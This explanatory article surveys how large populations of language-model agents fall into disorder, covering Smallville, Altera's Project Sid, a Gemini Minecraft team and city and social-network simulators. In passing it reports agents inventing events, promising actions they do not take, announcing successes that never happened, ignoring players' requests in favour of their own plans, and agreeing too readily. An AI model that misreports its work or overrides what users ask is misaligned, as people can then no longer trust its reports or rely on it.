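# Disorder and Collapse in Large Populations of Language-Model Agents

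## What it means for a population of AI agents to fall into disorder

A population of AI agents is a group of programs that each run on a large language model, share an environment and affect one another. Some populations simulate a village, a market or a social network with no human users. Others do practical work, such as writing software in one codebase. According to *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), published by Claude's developer, Anthropic, agents could interact with one another more often than with people before anyone understands how to make those interactions go well.

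Populations of language-model agents can fail in ways that no single agent does alone, and "collapse" has become a loose term for any such failure. Without definitions, starting with "agent", it is hard to interpret the evidence on whether larger populations fail more often and what keeps a population stable.

### The parts of an agent

A language model is a program that takes in a text, produces a likely continuation and then stops. An agent runs the model in a loop, so no human has to prompt each step. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is any operation that the surrounding software lets the model request, such as sending a message, editing a file or walking to a café in a simulated town. The software carries out the request and, as the software developer Simon Willison explains, feeds the outcome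 back into the model, which produces the next request.

Two other parts shape what the model produces. The instructions are a standing text that sets out the agent's role, goal and rules. The memory is a store outside the model, from which the software picks a few entries at each step. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, puts the parts into one formula:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, m_t)$$

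At step *t*, the agent samples its action *a* from a probability distribution that depends on the instructions *I*, the current observation *o*, and the memories *m* that the software has retrieved. The model's parameters θ, which are the numbers produced by training, stay fixed while the agent runs.

Everything an agent carries from one step to the next is therefore in its memory or its environment. If the agents' instructions don't change, one agent can influence another only by changing what the other observes or remembers. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of action that can do this: producing language, and changing the environment directly, such as by editing a software repository. A shared environment is a world, platform, resource or codebase whose state all the agents read and change. Unlike a message, which reaches its recipients, a change to a shared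 environment reaches whichever agents look at it next, including those that have never communicated with the agent that made the change.

### Smallville, 2023

Histories of these societies usually start with Smallville. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) placed 25 agents in a small game world with houses, a café, a bar, a college and shops, and ran them on a version of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Each agent began with one paragraph about its job and its neighbours. A server kept track of the town's state, including where each agent stood, what it was doing and whether the coffee machine was on. At every time step, the server applied the agents' actions and sent each agent information about what was within its visual range.

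The model could not read an agent's whole history at once, so much of the design concerns memory. Every observation went into a list, the memory stream, as a plain English sentence. When an agent had to act, the software scored the entries and passed the best ones to the model:

$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

An entry's recency score was multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the entry was last retrieved. The model rated importance from 1, for brushing teeth, to 10, for a break-up. Relevance measured how close the entry was in meaning to the current situation. The software rescaled all three scores to run from 0 to 1.

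Two more processes, reflection and planning, wrote their output back into the same list. Two or three times a day, reflection prompted the model to draw general conclusions from recent entries, such as that a student named Klaus is devoted to his research. Planning outlined the day in five to eight blocks and then split them into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, the model would pick whatever seemed plausible at the moment, and Klaus would eat lunch at 12, at 12:30 and again at 1.

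Those three lunches are a failure of agent-level coherence, meaning agreement between what one agent says, believes and does. (Words like "believes" are shorthand here, as Park and colleagues say of their own usage.) Collective coherence is the ability of a population to hold common decisions, roles or rules over time. Smallville offered a modest test of it. The researchers gave one agent, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party, gave another, Sam, a plan to run for mayor, and ran the town for two game days. By the end, 13 of the 25 agents knew of the party and 8 knew of the candidacy. The share of possible pairs that knew each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74. Twelve agents had heard Isabella's invitation, and five turned up. Three of the seven absentees cited other commitments; the other four expressed interest when interviewed but had made no plan to go.

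The news spread and the party took place, but fewer than half the invited guests came. Nothing collapsed, though two days is a short time and a party requires little coordination. Some of the small errors are more revealing. Isabella told an interviewer that Sam would make an announcement the next day, although the two had never discussed one. An agent named Tom was sure he had to talk politics at the party but unsure whether there was a party. Isabella also rarely turned down a suggestion, and after other agents suggested enough literary ideas, she professed a strong interest in literature. Park and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, had made the agents too agreeable.

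The Smallville study also included an ablation, an experiment that removes components to see what depends on them. A hundred people ranked agents' interview answers by believability. The full design ranked highest, and the rating fell with each further removal of reflection, planning and observation. This is good evidence about individual agents, but it provides no evidence on whether the town would have held together without reflection or planning, because every interview drew on the same two days, which the agents had spent with the full design.

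### Six outcomes that get called collapse

Isabella's invented announcement is harmless if it stays in one agent. If Isabella had mentioned it to Tom, his memory would have contained a sentence about Sam's announcement with nothing to mark it as made up, and he could have passed it on. Errors can spread between agents this way, and *Project Sid* (2024), which put up to a thousand agents into the video game Minecraft, lists this spread among the reasons groups of agents stall.

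Agents can fail to agree without any of them making an error. They need one answer, such as a meeting place or a file format, but keep preferring different ones, each of which may be sensible.

A population can also fail in the opposite way, by converging on a bad choice. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studies a naming game in which random pairs of agents each choose one of two words and score points if they match. Neither word earns more than the other, so whichever one the population settles on is a convention, an arbitrary choice that works because others make it too. Interaction may drive everyone to an option that the agents did not favour when asked individually, and that option may carry a social bias. Such a population would pass any test of collective coherence. Its problem is too much order, so a remedy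 that made agents agree faster would break a deadlock but make this problem worse. Having many copies of one model adds to the risk. As Anthropic points out, agents differ only in their context, surrounding software and underlying model, so where these are alike, many agents will probably make the same bad decision.

A shared resource can run out even when every agent reasons correctly. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a game that shows how. A group of *n* agents harvests a stock *S*, which starts at its maximum. In each round, an agent takes either *S*/2*n* or, if it harvests intensively, *S*/*n*. If all agents show restraint, half the stock remains and grows back to the maximum by the next round. If all harvest intensively, nothing remains to grow back, and the harvest ends permanently after that round. Yet within any round,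 an intensive harvester earns twice as much as a restrained one, whatever the others do. The game is therefore a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all of them lose if they all do so.

Populations can also lose their rules or their members. Agents may ignore laws that are still formally in force, and in some simulations agents die, for example when their energy runs out. These two losses are often grouped together, but either can happen without the other. For example, agents may starve in a town where everyone follows the law.

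Activity without content is the easiest outcome to miss because the numbers of agents and messages still look normal. Agents keep posting and replying, but their messages don't address what other agents said or contain anything other agents use. Detecting this requires reading the messages or checking whether one message changes the next.

"Collapse" is better reserved for a lasting loss of something the population needs, such as its members, its shared resource or its working rules. A fully depleted resource qualifies, as does a town whose agents have all died. A deadlock qualifies only if it lasts and the population needed the decision it blocked. A harmful convention that everyone follows may not qualify, which is a reason to track it separately.

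### How to tell whether size is the cause

Smallville always had 25 agents, so if the party had failed, no one could have said whether a town of ten would have managed it. A size effect is a change in collective behaviour caused by changing *N*, the number of agents that can affect one another in one environment, while other conditions stay fixed. Direct tests of size effects were rare when Flint and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025. The vast majority of studies compared a single agent with a group of one fixed size, which can show that groups differ from individuals but not how group behaviour changes between 25 agents and 250.

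Adding agents usually changes other things too, and four of those changes can be mistaken for an effect of population size.

Agents with more neighbours have more to read. Smallville's server told each agent about everything within sight, so doubling the population of the same map would roughly double what each agent took in. Anthropic's engineers use the term "context rot" for the gradual decline in how accurately a model recalls the text in front of it as that text gets longer. A large group may therefore fail because its members are overloaded, and a single agent given the same amount of text might do just as badly. An experimenter can control for this by capping what each agent reads at every population size *N*, or by padding what agents in the small group read to match.

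More members can also mean a smaller share of any common benefit. In the public goods game that Willis and colleagues use, each agent keeps one unit or contributes it, and the game doubles the contributions and splits the total equally. With *n* players, of whom *c* contribute, each receives

$$\frac{2c}{n} \;+\; 1 \text{ if it kept its unit}$$

A contributor therefore gets back 2/*n* of its own unit, which is 0.50 in a group of 4 and less than 0.01 in a group of 256. Selfish play in the larger group may therefore be a response to this much lower return rather than to group size itself.

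Economists faced the same problem with human subjects. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, separated the number of people from the marginal return, which is what each person gets back per unit contributed. If the multiplier rises in proportion to *N*, the return stays constant, and any remaining change is what they called a "pure numbers" effect. (In the game above, holding the return at 0.50 with 256 players would take a multiplier of 128, not 2.) Comparing groups of 4 and 10, they found more free-riding in the larger groups when the return shrank, but no statistical support for an effect of numbers alone. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, extended the method to groups of 40 and 100, with returns of 0.30 and 0.75 at every size. A fixed multiplier is still a legitimate choice for studying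 what happens when more agents share the same benefit, but it cannot isolate numbers as the cause.

The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of agents. Twenty-five agents form 300 possible pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. If any contact can pass on an error or start a quarrel, a large population will have more trouble per hour simply because it has more contacts per hour. Coordination also generates text. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that multi-agent systems use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task, partly because of duplicated context and coordination messages. Comparisons between populations therefore depend on how time is measured. Flint and colleagues count time in rounds of *N* pairwise interactions, where *N* is the number of agents, so each agent takes part in two per round on average, whatever the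 population size. Measures of success also need to account for population size. Smallville ended with about 222 acquainted pairs, or 74 per cent of the possible pairs among its 25 agents, but the same number would be only 0.04 per cent of the possible pairs among a thousand.

Hardware limits can also make a population look disordered. Simulating 25 agents for two game days took Park and colleagues several days and cost thousands of dollars. In larger runs, the hardware may fail before the society breaks down, and an agent waiting for an overloaded server looks just like one ignoring its neighbours. *Project Sid*'s runs with more than 1,000 agents overloaded the Minecraft server and left agents sporadically unresponsive.

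The naming game avoids all four problems, which makes it a good example of a clean test. Each agent remembers a fixed number of recent encounters, so the amount it reads does not grow with *N*. Its points depend on one partner's choice, not on a share of a pool. Time is scaled to the population size. For large populations, the researchers replace live calls to the model with stored tables of its answer probabilities for every possible memory, which removes most of the computing load. The model and the pair of words stay the same while *N* changes. However, the game's world is very simple, with two words, no map and no shared environment to damage. Changing only *N* is much harder in richer worlds.

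Studies also differ in ways other than population size, such as run length. Smallville had 25 agents throughout, but within two days some of them had learned that the bar existed and begun going there for lunch, which made them less believable. If a two-day run with 25 agents were compared with a two-week run with 500, this kind of drift would look like an effect of population size. The choice of model matters too. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put ten agents in each of five simulated towns and varied only the models behind them, so population size cannot explain why the towns turned out differently.

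Agents' instructions can produce a collective result almost by themselves. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) simulates discussions in which 80 per cent of the agents privately oppose a policy, and their instructions include the goal "Share your thoughts while fitting in." That goal, and not only the size of the group, is a likely cause of any conformity. The study sensibly tests the effect of size by comparing groups of 10, 20, 30 and 40 agents while keeping the ratio of opponents to supporters at four to one. If the ratio had changed as the groups grew, its effect could have been mistaken for an effect of size.

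A chance event early in a run can also change how the whole population develops, so a single run at each size may show little more than chance. Flint and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each pairing of model and words at a population of 24. Running Smallville that many times would have cost millions of dollars, since each run cost thousands.

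## Project Sid: up to a thousand agents in Minecraft

In 2024 the company Altera tried to build agent societies much larger than Smallville's 25. Its co-founder, the computational neuroscientist Robert Yang, had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to build what the company calls "digital humans". Altera put its agents into Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials, craft them into tools and roam an open landscape. Its technical report, *Project Sid*, covers populations of 25 to 500 agents and mentions runs with more than 1,000. The report proposes an explanation for why groups of agents get stuck and an agent design meant to prevent this.

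### From a bagel to a pickaxe

Altera's explanation begins with a single agent. Someone asks a villager what it is eating, and the model generates a plausible answer, "a bagel", although the villager is eating nothing. Later prompts include this answer, which implies that the villager has food, so the villager stops looking for any.

Agents in groups can also mislead each other because many use one model call for speech and a separate one for action. In Altera's example, an agent named Bob asks an agent named Abby for a pickaxe. Abby's speech call produces "Sure thing!", but her action call doesn't take the promise into account and picks "explore". Bob may then try to mine with a pickaxe that does not exist. Each of Abby's outputs is reasonable by itself, so a model with better factual knowledge could make the same mistake.

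The obvious fix is to generate speech and action in a single call. Altera rejected this, arguing that it becomes unmanageable once an agent also has to control its gaze, face and limbs. That may be true of robots and elaborate game characters, but the agents in these experiments mainly talked and acted, and Altera reported no comparison with the single-call version.

Altera's blog post *What is Project Sid?* describes the same weakness in a chain of command. A queen orders an iron pickaxe from managers, who pass the job to workers. If one agent in the chain communicates badly, later actions drift further and further from what the queen wanted.

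### How correction changes the arithmetic

Altera did not measure how often its agents' model calls went wrong. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each call has a 1 per cent chance of introducing an error and that the calls are independent. The chance that 100 calls are all free of error is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

If 25 agents make 100 calls each, the expected number of errors is 25, and the chance of none at all is about one in 80 billion. Any sizeable population will therefore contain errors. (Independence is a generous assumption for agents that share a model.)

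But this sum counts the errors that happen, whether or not they last. Suppose that at each step an agent without a false belief acquires one with probability *e*, and an agent with a false belief drops it with probability *r*. In the long run, the share of time an agent spends in error is

$$\frac{e}{e+r}$$

With *e* at 0.01 and no correction, the share is 100 per cent, because every agent eventually goes wrong and stays wrong. A 10 per cent chance of correction per step lowers the share to 9 per cent, and a 50 per cent chance to 2 per cent.

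Agents can also pass errors on. If each agent in error misleads an average of *b* others per step, errors stay fairly rare when *b* is well below *r* and spread widely when *b* is above it. This condition doesn't depend on the number of agents, so in this simple model a larger population is at greater risk only if its members also hear from more agents per step or check less of what they hear.

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) measured error correction in 500 chains of two or three language models. Each model received a question on a subject such as photosynthesis or the Roman Empire, along with all earlier answers in the chain. In the three-model chains, a score for unsupported claims (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. The researchers also tracked claims from one model to the next, and found that 54.6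 per cent of transitions corrected or weakened an error, while only 7.3 per cent made an error worse. Correction also removed some good material. Another 15.2 per cent of transitions were deletions or overcorrections, and factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

The order of the models makes these figures hard to interpret. GPT-5.3's average score is exactly the average of the two first-position scores, and Llama's is identical to the third-position score, so GPT-5.3 apparently always went first and Llama always third. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having a more careful model at the end of the chain. Revision probably helps too, since Jamshidi and colleagues report that a single model revising its own answer scored 0.371, against 0.418 for one unrevised answer. Still, a model that receives a draft to improve is in a much better position than Bob, who has only Abby's claim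 and needs something to check it against, such as the contents of his own inventory.

### How PIANO works

Altera's remedy was PIANO (Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration), a design that divides an agent into ten modules that run at the same time. Yang explained to Mitchell (2025), in *'Digital humans' in a virtual world*, that modules of this kind can be copies of one language model with different prompts. One prompt is for inferring another agent's goals, another is for planning, and so on. Because every module reads and writes ordinary language, engineers can connect them without training anything new.

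The modules communicate through a shared store called the agent state. Each module reads from the state and writes its results back, keeping no record of its own. This lets modules run at different speeds. Reflex modules use small, fast neural networks instead of a language model, so an agent can respond to a threat while a slower module is still generating the agent's goals.

Abby's case shows how the parts are meant to work together. Bob's request enters the agent state, where the social awareness module uses it to update Abby's picture of Bob. A filter, which Altera calls a bottleneck, then selects part of the state and passes it to a module called the Cognitive Controller. The designers choose what always gets through, such as social information if they want sociable agents. The controller makes one high-level decision, such as giving Bob the pickaxe, and broadcasts it to the other modules.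 The talking module bases its reply on that decision and the skill module turns it into moves in the game, so in principle Abby can no longer promise one thing and do another.

A separate module, action awareness, handles the bagel problem. It compares the result the agent expected from an action with the result the game reports. If Abby tries to craft a pickaxe and the inventory still contains none, the module records the mismatch in the agent state before the false belief that Abby has one can carry into later prompts.

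Anything the filter leaves out cannot influence the decision. PIANO also operates only within individual agents, so Abby's controller coordinates her speech with her actions, but no controller coordinates her with Bob.

### The experiments

Altera tested the design in several separate experiments, which differ in much more than the number of agents.

| Task | Agents | Length | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
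| Collecting items, out of one another's reach | 25 | 30 minutes | 5 |
| Collecting items for longer | 49 | 4 hours | Repeated, number not given |
| Forming relationships | 50 | Over 4 hours | Not given |
| Choosing roles in a village | 30 | 20 minutes | 3 per condition |
| Voting on a tax | 29 | 20 minutes | 4 per condition |
| Spreading memes and a religion | 500 | 2.5 hours | 1 |

In the first experiment, the 25 agents started with nothing and had instructions to explore and gather. After half an hour they held 17 different kinds of item on average. Some had fewer than five and the best had 30 to 40, mainly because some started in rich countryside and others had to find their way out of caves. Agents without the action awareness module collected fewer kinds. This is good evidence for the first half of Altera's diagnosis, that comparing expectations with results helps an individual agent.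 The underlying model also mattered, since only GPT-4o, then the newest model Altera had, reached this level.

The 49 agents in the longer run worked under the same conditions. Together they found about 320 kinds of item, roughly a third of those in the game, and then the total levelled off. This total combines the finds of separate explorers, who probably got stuck at the same obstacles because they all ran on the same design, so the plateau is not evidence of a society stagnating.

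The social awareness experiments tested whether agents can tell what others are like. In the 50-agent society, Altera compared how likeable each agent was according to its written personality with how likeable it was according to other agents' descriptions. For each extra point of likeability in the written personality, the likeability in the descriptions rose by about 0.37 points when agents had the module and about 0.16 when they didn't. The correlations were 0.81 with the module and 0.62 without it, so even agents without it could often tell who was more likeable. A language model scored both the personalities and the descriptions using the same prompt, which may have inflated the agreement between them.

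This experiment also contains one of the few results in *Project Sid* where having more agents clearly helps. The correlation was 0.65 among agents judged by at least one other agent, and 0.91 among those judged by at least 11. The increase could simply come from averaging many noisy opinions, and all of these judges belonged to the same population of 50.

Social awareness had a clearer effect on the division of labour. Thirty agents with identical personalities lived in one village and had the same goal, to survive together and run the village efficiently. Every 5 to 10 seconds each agent reconsidered its personal subgoal, and GPT-4o later sorted sequences of these subgoals into roles. With the social awareness module, the agents took on roles such as farmer, miner, guard and engineer, and mostly kept them. Their actions also matched their roles, with guards crafting fences and farmers gathering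 seeds. Without the module, the agents' subgoals were much alike and their roles did not persist.

The prompt for choosing a subgoal explains a good part of this. It included summaries of what everyone else was doing, which gave each agent the information it needed to pick something different. It also instructed the agent to keep its current subgoal unless it had none or had already achieved it, so roles persisted partly because of the instructions. Calling the result "emergent" is therefore an overstatement, although the ablation indicates that information about others made a difference.

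### The tax vote

The tax experiment is the most interesting for studying collective coherence because it tests whether a population can follow a rule and then change it. Twenty-five ordinary agents lived under a constitution that required them to put 20 per cent of their inventory into a community chest. Three additional agents, called influencers, campaigned for or against taxes, and a remote election manager ran the vote.

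Every two minutes, agents had 20 seconds to pay tax. Five minutes into the run, the agents gave their opinions of the constitution. The election manager turned these opinions into amendments, the ordinary agents voted on them, and at ten minutes everyone received the amended constitution. Five more rounds of tax collection followed.

Before the vote, agents paid roughly the required 20 per cent, whatever the influencers told them. In the run with anti-tax influencers that Altera describes in detail, the new constitution lowered the rate to 5–10 per cent, and average payments fell to 9 per cent. Pro-tax influencers had the opposite effect. When Altera froze the constitution and ignored the amendments, payments stayed where they were, so the influencers changed behaviour by changing the law rather than by talk alone.

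This is a neat result, and the frozen constitution is a well-chosen control. However, the 5–10 per cent figure came from the researchers, who wrote in an anti-tax influencer's instructions that 20 per cent was far too high and 5–10 per cent about right. The agents copied a number from one prompt into a shared document and then obeyed it. Their obedience is also less surprising than it would be in people, since developers train language models to follow written instructions. The agents had little reason to cheat, and no one would have caught them if they had, because Altera left out guards and police to keep the experiment simple. Twenty minutes of voluntary compliance does not show how well the agents would follow the law if paying the tax hurt them.

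Altera also ran the vote with a reduced architecture that kept only memory, skill execution and the Cognitive Controller. Payments then rose after the constitutional change under both kinds of influencer, and Altera concluded that the missing modules are necessary for influence to spread properly. Because Altera removed nearly all the modules at once, the result cannot show which one mattered. Taken literally, the list of what was kept also leaves out the talking module, which would make it hard for influencers to persuade other agents in conversation. Altera did not explain why payments rose.

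### Five hundred agents and a parody religion

The largest run that Altera analysed had 500 agents on one map. About 200 lived in six towns and 300 in the countryside. Twenty of the townspeople were priests instructed to convert everyone they met to Pastafarianism, a parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster.

Topics varied by town, with agents in Woodhaven often discussing the environment and those in Clearwater preferring pranks. Agents in the countryside produced fewer of these memes per head than agents in towns. The setup implies that towns were about sixteen times as densely populated, so agents there had many more neighbours. The difference fits the arithmetic above, in which ideas and errors spread according to how many others an agent hears from.

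By Altera's count, the religion kept spreading for more than two hours without levelling off. Altera counted an agent as a convert once it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert once it said "pasta" or "spaghetti". Agents could move up this scale but never down, so the total could not fall even if every convert lost interest. An agent that rejected the Spaghetti Monster by name would also have counted as a convert. The run shows that a phrase can spread from 20 agents in one town to agents in others, but not whether the population came to share a belief.

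The automatically generated list of memes includes dance parties, meditation circles and "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome", described as an error pattern of over-reliance on particular resources. Agents in the 500-agent world apparently still fell into the kind of repetition that PIANO was supposed to reduce. Altera did not report how many were affected.

### Does a coherent agent make a coherent society?

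None of these experiments removed the Cognitive Controller. Even the reduced architecture kept it, and the other ablations removed action awareness or the social modules. *Project Sid* also does not report how often agents said one thing and did another. The central idea, that a bottleneck and a single decision keep agents' speech consistent with their actions, is plausible, but the report's evidence supports the usefulness of the surrounding modules instead.

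The evidence on population size has an even bigger gap. All the ablations used 50 agents or fewer. The 500-agent run was not repeated, and there was no ablated version or smaller run with the same map, density and priests to compare it with. The runs in the table, which range from 25 agents to 500, also differ in task, length and the agents' instructions. The runs with more than 1,000 agents overloaded the server and yielded no analysed results. Yang told Mitchell that running 1,000 agents simultaneously is much harder engineering than running 100 or 10. Altera's success in doing so is an engineering achievement, but it doesn't show how population size affects the agents' behaviour.

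Short runs are a further limitation, because a society that will collapse on its third day can look healthy after 20 minutes. Akkil and colleagues contrast Project Sid's four hours with the 15 days of their own towns. They also point out that Sid's populations were largely homogeneous and ran on a single model.

Altera openly assumed that better interactions between individual agents will produce better civilisations, and that past some threshold those civilisations will sustain and improve themselves. The example of the queen's pickaxe supports this, since one bad interaction ruins the work of the whole chain of agents. But fixing every interaction is not enough if the agents have different goals or all share the same wrong one. Altera encountered a version of this problem when highly goal-driven agents that talked little made the fastest technical progress, then failed at tasks that required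 them to adapt to others. The company responded by letting agents keep their own goals while paying attention to social influence, but it published no measurements of how well this worked.

In BBC Science Focus' *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village*, Yang later said that groups of agents fell into endless loops of polite agreement or chased goals they could not reach, and that the team had to add mechanisms to make sure the society "wouldn't collapse". An agent that sincerely agrees with its neighbour and acts on that agreement is fully coherent by PIANO's standard, so the loop arises from the interaction between agents rather than from incoherence within either one. The article does not specify the added mechanisms, so it is impossible to tell how much of the stability came from them and how much from PIANO.

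*Project Sid* reports some limits. The agents had no vision and poor spatial reasoning, which made it hard for them to navigate or build things together. They lacked strong drives such as survival, curiosity and community. Because the underlying models had learned from human writing, the agents could not show how a society invents democracy or money from scratch. Altera also had trouble defining success. Yang asked Mitchell how many religions a functioning society should have, and whether it is good for one agent to convince everybody if the idea is misinformation. Without answers to such questions, the spread of Pastafarianism could count as cultural progress or as 20 agents spamming a town.

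### From villagers to spreadsheets and dragons

No one seems to have published an independent repetition of the 500-agent run. BBC Science Focus reports that when Altera opened its servers to the public, players found that the agents ignored requests and wandered off to pursue their own plans. By August 2025, when the technology investor Prosus (2025) led a $30 million funding round, Altera had become Fundamental Research Labs and was shifting from simulations to practical work. Its main product is now Shortcut, an agent that works in spreadsheets. In November 2026, Fundamental Research Labs (2026) announced a new executive to help it build AI tools for investors.

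The closest recent comparison is Google DeepMind's *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), which gave four agents the single goal of killing the dragon at the end of the game. The agents succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. The researchers connected them to the game through Mineflayer, a software library that turns the state of the game into text, as Altera had, but added none of Altera's modules for social awareness or for coordinating speech with action. Each player was a general-purpose coding agent with a private memory, a shared team memory, and instructions to check the result of every action and report honestly.

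The agents still divided up the work. Ten minutes in, one agent proposed a set of roles in the chat, and within a minute another replied with a different plan. The team soon settled into scouting, mining, toolmaking and preparing a portal. A prompted module for social awareness may be less necessary with a much stronger model.

Agents here also made Abby's mistake, and it was again corrected. One agent's program announced a success that had not happened, and the agent retracted the message two minutes later. Another agent reported returning with twelve portions of blaze powder, a vital ingredient, one second after it had burned to death carrying them. A teammate pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. The agents also shared useful knowledge through the same channels. Nineteen minutes into the run, one warned the others about a quirk in the crafting software, and all four agents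 wrote programs that included a fix for it, 655 in total.

These are single incidents from one run on Easy difficulty, and 22 per cent of the programs ended in an error. Faldor and colleagues did not test the agents without the shared memory or without the instruction to verify, so it isn't clear which of them led the agents to check claims, or whether the model would have checked anyway. With four players, each agent had only three others' claims to check, and the whole team exchanged only 229 messages in more than a day. In a town of 500 villagers who talk often, an agent would have far more claims to verify and would often be too far away to see for itself.

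## Simulations of thousands to millions of agents

Project Sid's Minecraft server had trouble with just over a thousand agents, but other projects report populations of a million or even a billion. Most reach these sizes by calling the language model far less often than once per agent per step.

A timing test of AgentSociety, a simulator that calls the model for every agent, indicates how much hardware is needed without such shortcuts. *A Parallelized Framework for Simulating Large-Scale LLM Agents with Realistic Environments* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports running the model for 30,000 agents on 24 graphics processors. Each agent made about one call per five minutes of simulated time, and simulating those five minutes took 252 seconds. At that rate, a million agents would need about 670 processors to run in real time, and a billion would need about 670,000. These figures are for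 a small model that reads only about 350 tokens per call.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a trade-off between computing power, run time, the number of agents and the accuracy of each agent's behaviour. The largest simulations mostly give up accuracy, but in different ways.

### AgentTorch: one answer for thousands of agents

Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, used a framework called AgentTorch to simulate all 8.4 million residents of New York City during the COVID-19 pandemic. The simulated residents repeatedly decided whether to work and whether to isolate at home. The prompt for each decision included a person's age, gender, location and income, recent case numbers, the time since the pandemic began and any stimulus payment. The language model had to answer yes or no.

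Many residents would produce exactly the same prompt, because the simulation sorts people into bands of age and income and gives them the same news. Chopra and colleagues call each distinct combination an archetype. The software asks the model the same question *M* times for archetype *k* and uses the share of yes answers as a probability:

$$p_k \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \xi_{k,j}$$

Here ξ is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each agent of that archetype then decides by a separate weighted coin toss. With *K* archetypes and *A* kinds of decision, a step takes *K* × *A* × *M* calls, however many agents there are.

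If only gender (two categories) and age (ten bands) mattered, there would be 20 archetypes. Querying the model three times for each would take 60 calls per decision, regardless of population size. The New York simulation needed about 400 calls for each weekly decision by the entire city, or about one call per 21,000 residents. Over 16 weeks, that is about 6,400 calls, compared with 134 million if the model were called separately for each resident every week.

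However, these are barely agents in the sense used so far. They have no memories of their own and never talk. They affect one another only by spreading the virus and through totals such as the case numbers in the prompt, so a rumour or a quarrel cannot start. Their steadiness also comes partly from averaging over so many agents. If 21,000 agents each toss a fair coin, the share of heads will almost always be within one percentage point of 50%.

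The simulated changes in employment correlated positively with real ones in three of the city's five boroughs. Chopra and colleagues also compared archetypes with hand-written rules for all 8.4 million residents and with 300 individually prompted agents, whose results they scaled up to the whole city. The average squared error in forecasting unemployment was 25 for archetypes, 41 for the rules and 57 for the 300 agents. Chopra (2025) argues in *New Paper at AAMAS 2025* that the scale of a simulation often matters more than the sophistication of each agent. This comparison can't establish that, because the 300 agents differed from the archetypes in design as well as number. Running the archetype version with 300 agents would have separated the two effects. Forecasting error is also a measure of realism, and a realistic simulation of a city in crisis might be very unstable.

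### OASIS: a million users, most of them inactive

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates the social networks X and Reddit. It gives each agent its own memory but activates only a few agents at a time. A database stores their shared environment, which consists of users, posts, comments, likes, follows and past actions. When an agent becomes active, a recommendation system picks posts for it to read. On the simulated X, some posts come from accounts the agent follows, ranked by likes, and others come from accounts it doesn't follow but whose posts match its interests. On the simulated Reddit, the ranking combines votes with freshness, so a new post ranks level with one 12.5 hours older that has ten times its net upvotes. The agent then chooses from up to 21 actions, including doing nothing, and the software updates the database.

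Limiting the length of each agent's feed prevents one of the usual problems of size, because an agent among a million users need not read more than an agent among a hundred.

In the million-agent run, each ordinary user had a 1 per cent chance of acting at each step, and each of 196 "core" users with large followings had a 10 per cent chance. The model therefore had to serve only about 10,000 agents per step. The run lasted 60 steps, which at three minutes per step is three hours of simulated time, and it took 24 graphics processors up to a week. The chance that an ordinary user never acted at all is

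$$0.99^{60} \approx 0.55$$

So more than half of the million users probably did nothing during the entire run.

In replays of 198 real cases of information spreading on X, with 100 to 700 users each, OASIS roughly matched the number of people reached, but its chains of reposts were too short. Its agents were also more easily influenced than people by a first dislike. When a comment started with one, agents added more dislikes or gave fewer likes, while human users tended to make up for it with likes.

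Unlike most projects of this kind, OASIS directly compares populations of different sizes. Yang and colleagues placed the same 196 core users in populations of 196, 10,196 and 100,196 and asked them for advice on whether a writer should risk attempting a great novel. The advice was more varied at 10,196 than at 196, and a language model rated it more helpful with each increase in population. However, the core users were modelled on real accounts and all the added users were synthetic, so the mix of personalities changed along with the population size.

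In another experiment, agents saw false posts, some of which began with a dislike. The initial dislike made no visible difference among 100 agents, but among 10,000, comments disagreed more strongly with the disliked posts than with the others. Part of this difference may be statistical, because the larger population wrote 1,393 new comments per step and the smaller one 14, and chance can hide an effect in a small sample. But overall disagreement also rose with population size, which a larger sample alone would not cause. This is reasonable evidence that size changed behaviour, and here the group moved towards the truth. It is not evidence about collapse, because the agents had no common decision, role or rule to maintain.

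### AgentSociety: a model call for everyone

*AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a compute-intensive simulation of about 10,000 agents. Each agent has needs, emotions, a job and a bank balance, and lives in a city built from real map data. Separate programs track positions and accounts, while each agent stores its own social contacts. Agents look up nearby places or travel times when they need them, and they learn about one another through messages.

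The headline figure of 5 million interactions works out to about 492 per agent per day. Of those 492, about 466 are requests for city data such as places and routes, and only nine are messages to other agents.

The social experiments produced plausible results. In discussions of gun control, 39 per cent of agents became more extreme without intervention, and 52 per cent did when they received only messages they already agreed with. When they received only opposing messages, 89 per cent became more moderate. In a simulated hurricane, the share of residents travelling fell from 70–90 per cent to about 30 per cent and then recovered, much as it did in the real city. None of these experiments varied the number of agents. The hurricane simulation used 1,000 agents, and a study of inflammatory messages used hundreds. Piao and colleagues compared 1,000 agents with 10,000, but only to measure speed.

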